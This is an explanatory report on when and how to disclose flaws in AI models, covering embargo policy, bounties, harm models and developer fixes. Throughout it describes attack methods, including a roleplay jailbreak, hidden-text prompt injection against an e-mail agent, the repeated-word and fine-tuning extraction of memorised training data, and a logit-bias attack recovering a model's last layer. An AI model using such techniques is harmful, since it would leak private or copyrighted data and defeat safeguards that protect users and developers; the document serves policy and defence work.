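# Publication incentives and the timing of disclosing AI model vulnerabilities

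## Flaws in AI models and the steps from discovery to publication

AI vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a flaw in an AI model or in a product that runs on one. They may be the developer (the company that makes or runs the model), another firm with the same problem, a government or the public. Outsiders, including academics, security consultants and hobbyists, find many of these flaws. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail, and safety is rarely the only consideration. A finding can earn its author a conference paper or a cash reward, which come with deadlines and contracts.

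Most of the vocabulary for disclosing flaws in AI models comes from software security, whose practitioners have argued about disclosure for decades. In a well-known early case in AI, in February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and called their staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) showed that OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security when they argued for prompt and full release.

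*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw", a broader term than the "vulnerability" common in software, for any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a policy on a system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. The term applies whether or not anyone intended harm or has been harmed. An "incident" is an event in which the harm or violation has happened.

### Four kinds of flaw, and who can act on a warning

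A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. As a harmless example, suppose a homework tutor is set to give hints but never answers. A pupil asks it for a scene from a play in which a character reads out the solution to the exercise, and the tutor writes it. The attacker is the user, but when the stakes are higher, the victim is typically someone who has never used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Publishing a warning does little for the people at risk from such attacks, because they have no setting to change or update to install. Jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking are a partial exception, since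 a company that hears of one can at least speed up repairs to its own systems.

Data extraction means making a model reveal text it memorised in training, or other information it should not give out. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and tried to get the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after a jailbreak, reproduced at least 94% of the text of four books, two of them in the public domain, though most of the experiments on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less. The team released its comparisons for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain, so that readers could judge the likeness. The attacker is again a user, and the people harmed are those who own the text or appear in it. Someone whose password leaks this way can change it, but a novelist who cannot remove a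 book from a model may have to go to court, where published extraction results can serve as evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American copyright cases remarked that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works.

Model stealing means working out a model's internal parameters or design from its answers. Suppose a website estimates the price of a flat from its floor area *x*, using the formula *price = ax + b*, and keeps *a* and *b* secret. A visitor asks about a flat of 50 square metres and gets 200,000 euros, then asks about one of 100 square metres and gets 350,000. The extra 50 square metres cost 150,000 euros, so *a* is 3,000 and *b* is 50,000, and the visitor has the whole model. Large neural networks are harder to steal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites work showing that an exact copy is impossible, so attackers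 aim for a model that performs about as well. The theft harms the developer, who is also best placed to respond, by limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious ones. NIST cautions that a determined, well-funded attacker can get round both defences. Model stealing also affects users indirectly, because an attacker who knows a model's insides can mount stronger attacks of other kinds.

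An agent is a model with access to tools or accounts, such as a mailbox or a browser, and an agent exploit is an attack that makes it act against its own user. The common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an attacker could make an e-mail assistant end every summary with a pancake recipe by sending its user a message with that instruction in white text on a white background. An instruction to forward the user's bank statements could be hidden in the same way. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. A user who is warned can disconnect the mailbox or switch the feature off the same day, well before the developer has a fix.

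How much good a publication does depends heavily on this last point. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a risky finding will help attackers more than defenders. They consider whether attackers would have discovered it anyway and have the skill to use it, and whether a good defence exists and how easily it can be spread. One of their cautionary examples is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out the master key to an office, hotel or apartment block from any ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system, so tenants who read the paper learned of a danger they could not cheaply remove. The public is in a similar or worse position when it reads about a jailbreak.

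### An imaginary finding, with dates

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled software disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the following sequence: someone discovers a flaw and reports it, the vendor (the maker of the product) checks the report and prepares a fix, the public learns of the flaw and the fix, and users apply the fix. The end of that sequence changes when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can install a fix for everyone at once, before any announcement. The invented case below concerns a jailbreak of such a model.

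| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Discovery | A doctoral student notices that a certain way of asking gets a chatbot to break one of its rules. |
| 3 March to 19 April | Experiments | The student repeats the trick on 200 requests and tries it on three rival chatbots. |
| 20 April | Report | The student writes to all four developers and promises to publish nothing for 90 days. |
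| 4 May | Confirmation | Two developers reproduce the result. One sends an automatic reply and one sends nothing. |
| 8 June | Fix | One developer retrains its classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the trick. |
| 20 July | Publication | The 90 days are over and the student posts a paper. |

The student has the most freedom over timing during the experiments, when nobody else knows there is a flaw to disclose. A report on 3 March, with a single transcript attached, would have been possible but weak. Models routinely make mistakes, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a claim about a model has to meet a statistical standard that an ordinary software bug does not. The seven weeks of testing make the report more convincing, but they also produce the tables that a paper needs, so an outsider could not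 tell which purpose the delay served. A researcher who reports a flaw immediately may also find, days later, that it can no longer be studied. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted model cannot easily see which version they are using, and that a problem is no longer reproducible once the developer has dealt with it.

Reporting takes time too. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and that many AI researchers did not know the channels existed. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a student whose trick works on four companies' chatbots has to file four reports. Reporting to only one company saves a few days but leaves the other companies' users exposed.

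Confirming and fixing a flaw is mostly the developer's job. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain suggest that companies respond to a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days. But when Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, the only response was automated. Researchers can speed up the process by stating the exact model, the version and how they accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, but most reporting forms do not ask for them separately.

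The researcher makes the last decision, and can publish early if a developer stays silent, agree to wait longer, or keep to the announced date. Outside schedules influence this choice. For example, CERT/CC often sees vulnerability reports rise a few months before the big security conferences.

The book-extraction study followed much the same course. Ahmed and colleagues discovered in August 2025 that their procedure worked. On 9 September they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and promised to wait 90 days before publishing. The first three acknowledged the message. By 29 November Anthropic's chat product no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though nothing indicates that the report was the reason. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December. The promised wait did not depend on a fix, so they published the paper in January 2026.

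### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure

Under full disclosure, a finder makes everything public, usually including code or prompts that demonstrate the attack, and the vendor may get no advance notice. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, supporters argue that customers can then defend themselves and demand action, and that other researchers can check the claim. Supporters can add that secrecy protects nobody if attackers already know about the flaw. Independent discovery is common in some software. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list estimated that more than one party had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program. The contributor linked these duplicates to groups searching with language models.

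Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The period between the report and publication, which may be agreed or announced, is called an embargo. The main argument for an embargo is that it keeps the finding from attackers of middling ability while the defence is not ready. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves.

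Non-disclosure keeps a flaw from the public indefinitely, sometimes under a contract. Its supporters argue that attackers cannot use a flaw they never hear of, and this argument is stronger when no fix exists. It is very hard to test. CERT/CC notes that there is little data on the policy's results because the vulnerabilities are hidden by definition, and that some vendors like the policy because it spares them bad press.

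Besides choosing when to disclose a flaw, a researcher can choose how much to disclose. In limited disclosure, the researcher describes the flaw but withholds the working demonstration, to slow down anyone who wants to copy it. This compromise suits an agent exploit better than a jailbreak. Users can protect themselves from an agent exploit without knowing the technical details, for example by disconnecting their mailbox until further notice, but the public can do almost nothing with the news that a chatbot has a jailbreak.

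Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers making publication decisions should ask what choice they "want rolled out across the whole field". Researchers in a hurry sometimes reason that their own paper changes little because a rival group will publish the same thing next month. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for the decision, since everyone in a race can make the same excuse.

### Bounties, disclosure programmes and CVE numbers

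A disclosure programme is a published channel for reporting flaws, with rules on what outsiders may test and where to send their findings. A good one includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and within the rules. A bug bounty also pays people for reporting flaws. According to CISA (2024), American federal agencies must have a disclosure policy, but bounties are optional.

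The terms of an AI company's disclosure programme can decide whether a finding ever becomes public. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that elicit hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone may submit to it without signing such an agreement, publish once they have settled the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. A researcher who wants to publish may therefore do better with the unpaid programme. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

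A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public serial number for one specific vulnerability. The CVE Program issues these numbers through authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, so that everyone discussing a bug can be sure they mean the same one. Each number has a public record of what the vulnerability affects and how serious it is. Researchers can also cite the number as a credential in a talk or on a CV.

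AI models fit the CVE system awkwardly. The first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, CVE-2019-20634, covered model stealing. Outsiders could copy a classifier belonging to the security company Proofpoint by using the scores it gave out. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could identify only one other machine-learning entry. CVE numbers are rare for hosted services in general, where customers cannot see version numbers. And when a jailbreak works only on some attempts, there is no clear line between a broken model and a repaired one.

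The person who chooses when to publish a flaw may have obligations to a conference, a contract or a sponsor as well as to the people at risk, and these may affect the timing. The value of an embargo also depends on whether the flaw can be fixed before it ends. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the case for waiting in software rests on patches, which vendors can often write within weeks, which fully resolve the problem, and which reach many users automatically. With an AI model, a developer can often block a known attack without removing the underlying weakness, so the public may not be much safer when the embargo ends than when it began.

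## How embargoes work in software security

A software embargo usually ends on a date that the finder sets at the start. This gives the vendor time to write and test a fix before attackers can read about the flaw. It also puts pressure on the vendor to finish, because missing the date leaves customers exposed and brings bad press. Without a deadline, the vendor can keep putting off the repair in favor of work that brings in money. Finders who apply the same deadline to everyone avoid negotiating each case, and vendors that have seen them publish on time have reason to believe they will do it again.

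### The deadlines in use

CERT/CC has used a 45-day disclosure deadline since October 2000. As announced, the deadline applied whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Some people thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly please both sides.

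CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for publication. Staff may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would achieve much. It also rejects keeping quiet until a fix exists because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

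Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows twice as long. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period and can release a patch within 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

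The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch, because it protects only those who do. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see what changed, and a published explanation spares them that work.

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing its flaw reports within about a week of sending them to vendors. Each announcement names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The announcements are mainly for companies further down the supply chain. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip maker's driver, and the chip maker may have a fix for weeks before the phone maker builds it into an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that knows about a report can start asking for the fix. Willis acknowledged that the announcements would bring unwelcome attention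 to vendors that don't supply other companies, but said that these were now a minority of the cases.

The announcements also let outsiders check how well the deadline works. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed, after a median of 42 days. Only three had taken more than 90 days. Another six were past their deadline and still unfixed, and five of these concerned Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. The two oldest of the six dated from 17 March. So most vendors that Project Zero deals with finish in time, although the list cannot show how fast they would have been without a deadline. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team did not know when the fix had first reached a user's device.

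### Embargoes across many vendors

When a flaw is in a component that many products share, one vendor's fix can expose other vendors' customers. The usual solution is to tell the affected vendors in confidence and agree on a common release date. CERT/CC gives advance notice to anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution. That often includes vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, and can include operators of critical infrastructure.

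OpenAI proposed a more detailed procedure in October 2026, after a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. The maintainers (the people who look after the code), researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build and test a fix.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, and a distributor might adapt the fix to an older release.
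3. Governments are brought in. In the PHP case they included the White House and CISA.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators once the plan is settled.
5. The patch ships, and the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

The maintainers decide who to tell. Each participant is supposed to get only the information its job requires, which may be a list of warning signs or a working exploit.

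Including another organisation in an embargo protects more users on release day but adds another possible source of leaks. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five organisations and about 39% with 50. Someone may leak it accidentally, by sending a message to the wrong list or uploading a fix to a public code repository too early. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". Under its plan, the participants would reconsider the timetable after a leak, a revealing public patch or signs of an attack.

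### Does disclosure make vendors faster?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model the embargo as an economic problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a planner acting for the public chooses how long a flaw stays secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the repair but bears only part of its customers' losses, so left alone it tends to patch later than would be best for society. The planner can get it to patch sooner by shortening the embargo.

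Suppose finishing a patch one week earlier would cost a vendor 100,000 euros and spare its customers 300,000 euros in losses. Only 50,000 euros of those losses would come back to the vendor, through lost sales and complaints, so the vendor waits. If the flaw were public during that week, customers would lose 3 million euros and the vendor's share would be 500,000, which is more than the cost of finishing early. The threat of publication therefore gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and if it does, the larger losses are avoided.

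Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner has more leverage and can shorten the period further.

The best-known empirical test supports the claim that disclosure speeds up patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a 2% chance of finishing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that to almost 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors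 were faster than closed-source ones.

The effect is large, but it describes what vendors do once a flaw is public. A deadline is meant to produce the same urgency while the flaw is still secret. The Project Zero figures are consistent with deadlines working this way, but they include no comparison group.

Even when a vendor releases a fix quickly, publication gives attackers information. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker in which releasing an update reveals the flaw it fixes. Users may decide that the update is not worth the trouble of installing, and those who skip it become easier to attack. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily search for unknown flaws, because such a hacker would probably have found the flaw anyway and learns little from the announcement.

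### How often someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the fix is ready. Two 2017 studies estimated the chance of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, and reached quite different figures.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched the records of four software projects for serious flaws that two different parties had reported. Their revised figures follow.

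| Software | Flaws examined | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second reports of a flaw tended to come soon after the first. Herr and colleagues found that another party reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android ones within a month of the first report. These made up more than 60% of the rediscoveries they counted for each product.

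*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND, uses data on more than 200 exploits from a private group, called BUSBY in the study. All the exploits used flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The results varied considerably between periods, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points for the yearly figure.

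Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, many of them in products that large numbers of researchers and automated tools constantly examine. They counted Google's own testing system as a finder if the other report came from outside it. The RAND data came from people who wanted flaws for private use. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws with different methods, since careful reading of code often finds flaws that automated testing misses. Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues required only a second private report to the vendor.

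The counting periods also differ. Herr and colleagues compare their shares with RAND's yearly figure, but they could count duplicates only until a fix became public, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. Products with slow fixes therefore had more time to collect second reports. Records can also miss duplicates. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL's code for years when two parties independently found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

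The higher figures are probably the better guide for deciding on an embargo, because they describe the kind of flaws that people report to vendors. RAND's figures fit a government or company that keeps a private stock of flaws. Neither study could include criminals who find a flaw and tell nobody, so both sets of figures may be too low.

### A simple model of the harm

These considerations fit into a small calculation. Suppose that attackers have a constant chance *r* of finding a secret flaw on any given day. The probability that they have it by day *t* is then

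*p(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)*

Secret use by attackers costs users *h* a day. After publication many more attackers can join in and the cost rises to *H* a day, less a share *u* that warned users manage to avoid. A fix ends the harm. If the secret lasts until day *T*, when either the fix or the publication comes, the expected cost up to then is

*h × [T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r]*

and each day between publication and a later fix adds *H × (1 − u)*.

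The table shows four cases, using the illustrative values *r* = 0.001, *h* = 1, *H* = 5 and *u* = 0.

| Case | Cost while secret | Cost after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day embargo, fix on day 60 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Publication on day 30, fix on day 40 | 0.4 | 50 | 50.4 |
| No deadline, fix on day 200 | 18.7 | 0 | 18.7 |
| 90-day embargo, fix late on day 100 | 3.9 | 50 | 53.9 |

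In the second case, publication brings the fix forward by 20 days, but the result is still far worse than in the first, because ten days of open attack do more harm than two months in which attackers probably don't know about the vulnerability. Early publication would be better only if warned users avoided more than 97% of the harm that followed it.

The last two rows show that a fixed deadline can either reduce or increase harm. A finder who never threatens to publish may wait 200 days for a fix, with a harm of 18.7. With a deadline, the harm falls to 1.8 if the vendor finishes on day 60, but rises to 53.9 if the vendor is ten days late. On these numbers, the deadline reduces average harm as long as fewer than about a third of vendors miss it.

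Publishing early can reduce harm if attackers know about the flaw from the start. Waiting 60 days for a fix results in 60 units of harm. Publishing on day 7 and getting a fix ten days later results in 57, or 32 if users can avoid half of the harm after the warning. This is the reasoning behind Project Zero's seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The value of *r* is uncertain. At 0.001 a day, attackers have a 31% chance of finding the flaw within a year, which is higher than either study's overall estimate. Using RAND's yearly figure would reduce the harm from the 60-day wait from 1.8 to about 0.3. Using the pace of second reports in Android's first month would raise it to about 8, still much less than 50. The model also assumes that everyone installs the fix at once, so it understates the harm when users are slow to update. Its largest assumption is that a fix arrives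 at all, because without one the harm after publication continues indefinitely.

### The 2026 dispute over AI-found bugs

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. The projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who used language models to search for flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley proposed assuming that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and no longer handling such reports in secret.

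Stanley worried that others would rediscover the flaws, since anybody can run the same model on the same code. Stanley also worried about leaks, because maintainers were using public AI services to write fixes and announcements for flaws still under embargo, and the companies behind those services might train later models on the conversations.

A day later, Stanley said the projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing more accidents, and some details became public before software distributors had enough warning. Stanley also said that many maintainers now relied so heavily on AI tools that they resisted working without them on embargoed reports, and that making reports public from the first day would let a much larger group of volunteers help with repairs.

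Stanley passed on replies from colleagues who preferred the existing system. They said that some business contracts with AI companies promise that one customer's information will not reach another, and that new data takes around six months to appear in a public model, which is longer than the embargo. They also argued that searching with these services is slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

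The first two replies deal only with leakage, but two researchers with the same tool may find the same flaw independently. Only the third reply, about cost, addresses this possibility, and it looks weaker than it did in April. Groups that search Samba with language models already seem to find many of the same bugs. In the PHP case, the security company Calif found one of the two flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. These are anecdotes about people who reported their findings, so they do not establish how often attackers find the same flaws.

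Suppose, in the harm model, that AI tools are so good that attackers need only 20 days on average to find a flaw (*r* = 0.05). With the other values unchanged, an embargo with a fix on day 60 now results in a harm of 41. Publishing at once and getting a fix in ten days results in a harm of 50, or 25 if users can avoid half of it. Stanley's proposal therefore makes sense for flaws that users can work around, if the extra volunteers do speed up the repair. But keeping the flaw secret and fixing it by day 20 results in a harm of only about 7, so faster repair helps more than early publication.

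Several contributors wanted to use AI for that side of the problem. Lucas Holt argued that people who go public should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch, rather than leave the work to a stranger. Walton (2026) cited suggestions from Anthropic that models could check incoming reports, spot duplicates and draft fixes, but warned that a project needs thorough tests before it relies on them. In the end, Stanley did not abandon embargoes but just reminded colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services.

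Anthropic has since chosen shorter embargoes for flaws its models find in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to notify all of them before the flaw becomes public.

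A shorter deadline is hard on maintainers who already have too many reports. Anthropic says it will limit its submissions to a pace maintainers can sustain and include a suggested fix where it can. Whether 30 days is enough will depend on how much of the repair work AI can take over. Of the 57 resolved reports on Project Zero's 2026 list, vendors had closed only 19 within 30 days.

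## What a fix can do for a model

Developers' responses to a reported flaw range from filtering out a single kind of prompt to training a new model. More extensive fixes stop more variants of an attack but generally take longer, and a new model is unlikely to be ready within a 90-day embargo.

### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word several times in a row. Nasr and several colleagues soon found that some of this output was text the model had memorised in training. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) 90 days later, on 28 November.

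In the attack, the team asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated it several hundred times and then "diverged" into unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part came word for word from the training data. OpenAI does not publish that data, so the team searched for matches in about nine terabytes of text collected from the public web. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched exactly.

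About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports a total of 27,171 for the same amount. Automated tools found phone numbers or e-mail addresses in 9.5% of the 15,309 outputs the team checked.

When the researchers announced the attack, they distinguished a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, from an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of it. ChatGPT had two vulnerabilities: it had memorised a lot of its training text, and it could be made to depart from its usual chat behaviour. Asking it to repeat a word endlessly was only an exploit. OpenAI could patch that exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them, but the model would still contain the memorised text, which another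 exploit could extract.

A homework tutor that is meant to withhold answers may reveal one when a pupil asks for a scene from a play. If its developer blocks requests for plays, the pupil can ask for a letter from a fictional grandmother who has solved the exercise. Pupils will have other ways to ask as long as the tutor can produce the answer and writes fiction on request.

OpenAI patched the repeated-word attack, but the conference version of the paper describes a second attack that also extracted memorised text. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The researchers supplied 1,000 examples that taught the model to continue a text instead of holding a conversation. For GPT-3.5 this cost $3, and the share of outputs containing memorised text rose from 0.3% to 23.7%. The second attack also worked on GPT-4, which the repeated-word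 attack had not affected.

The most effective training examples were passages that the team had extracted with the repeated-word attack. When the team used 1,000 ordinary public documents instead, only 10.2% of GPT-3.5's outputs contained memorised text. An attacker who had saved those extracted passages could therefore still use them for fine-tuning after the patch. Nasr and colleagues thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to stop without significant changes to the service.

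### Blocking a pattern

The quickest fix is a filter that rejects requests matching a pattern, such as one word repeated 50 times. A programmer can write such a filter in minutes.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well filters and other quick defences work when a developer has seen only a few examples of a jailbreak. The researchers used six published types of jailbreak against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each type, a language model studied the examples and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and five defences learned from both. The researchers then tested each defence on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions it had never seen. For example, one type hid the request in a simple code. The defences learned from examples in a letter-shifting cipher, and the altered version used Morse code.

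One of the five defences, a pattern filter, needed only one example of each type of attack to cut the success rate of new attacks of that type by a factor of more than 15. It did much worse on the altered versions. This is unsurprising, because a pattern describes an attack's wording, which the attacker can change without changing the request.

A filter also stops some harmless requests. One that rejects repeated words would reject a teacher's request for a handwriting sheet and a programmer's request for filler text. Peng and colleagues measured this effect for five defences, using real conversations with ChatGPT. All five made the system refuse more often, though the researchers considered the increase acceptable.

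### Retraining a classifier

The best of the five defences was a retrained classifier that checked each request before it reached the model. Given one example of each type of attack, it blocked 99.6% of the similar attacks that would previously have worked and 93.6% of the altered ones.

This is impressive for a single example, but a patient attacker can try more than once. Suppose the classifier cuts an altered jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 3.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier still helps, because it gives the developer 50 chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

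The retrained classifier also blocked few additional harmless requests. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, and they acknowledged that training on the same kind of conversations used in the test probably helped. A real service could see more errors, and small error rates matter when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is an attack. If a new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of requests, it blocks about 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most 1,000 attacks.

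Retraining a classifier can be fast. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one that needed between 2 and 38 update steps, with a median of two, to reach its best performance against types of jailbreak it had not seen before. Attacks based on a fixed template took the fewest steps. Classifiers also need to be retrained repeatedly. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a small classifier on a live service went through six rounds of updates as three new jailbreak techniques and three neglected categories of harm came to light.

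Noticing an attack probably takes longer than training against it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards by analysing the model's answers. A private report removes the need for this by supplying the example directly. Publication supplies it too, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new jailbreak research and adds what it finds to its knowledge base. But a defence that relies on published papers receives the example on the same day as the attackers. An embargo gives the developer a head start, which may not need to be long if one example is enough to retrain a classifier.

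### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself by training it on examples in which the right response is to decline. It is slower than retraining a classifier because the developer has to check that the model's other abilities are intact and then release a new version. It can also make the model too cautious about related topics. A developer can quickly switch off a separate filter that blocks too much, but undoing a change to the model requires going back to an older version or training again.

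The attacks on ChatGPT showed that this kind of training had mostly hidden the model's memorised text rather than removed it. OpenAI had trained the chat version of GPT-3.5 to behave well in conversation and to avoid unwanted output, including recited training data. When Nasr and colleagues gave it random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output counted as memorised. A similar OpenAI model without the chat training produced at least 0.85%, about 40 times as much. That test alone would have suggested that the training had nearly solved the problem, but $3 of fine-tuning was enough to bring the memorised text back.

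More elaborate training has had similar trouble with jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues mention that a method called representation rerouting substantially improved models' resistance, but that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

### Changing the interface

Some attacks depend on a feature of the programming interface (API) through which other software sends requests to a model. If the developer removes or restricts that feature, the attacker cannot get around the fix by rewording the request. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, which recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models.

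To choose its next word, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, by multiplying them by a matrix *W*:

*scores = W × internal numbers*

The matrix *W* is the model's last layer. In one version of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, this layer uses 4,096 internal numbers to calculate 32,000 scores, one for each token, so the scores cannot all be independent.

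A tiny model might have two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and three tokens, whose scores are *a*, *b* and *a + b*. Someone who sees enough of its answers will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that the model has only two internal numbers. For a real model, the attacker collects a list of scores for each of several thousand prompts and calculates how many of the lists are independent. That count, called the rank, equals the number of internal numbers. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, an open model with 2,048 internal numbers, each of the first 2,048 lists was independent of the earlier ones, and later lists added only rounding noise.

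Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the rank and recovers *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. In the tiny example, the attacker cannot tell whether the model stores *a* and *b* or, say, their sum and difference.

No company showed users the full list of scores. But OpenAI and Google showed probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token, a feature called logit bias. An attacker could work out all the scores by boosting a few tokens at a time into the visible group and then correcting for the boost. Anthropic did not offer logit bias, so this attack did not work on its models.

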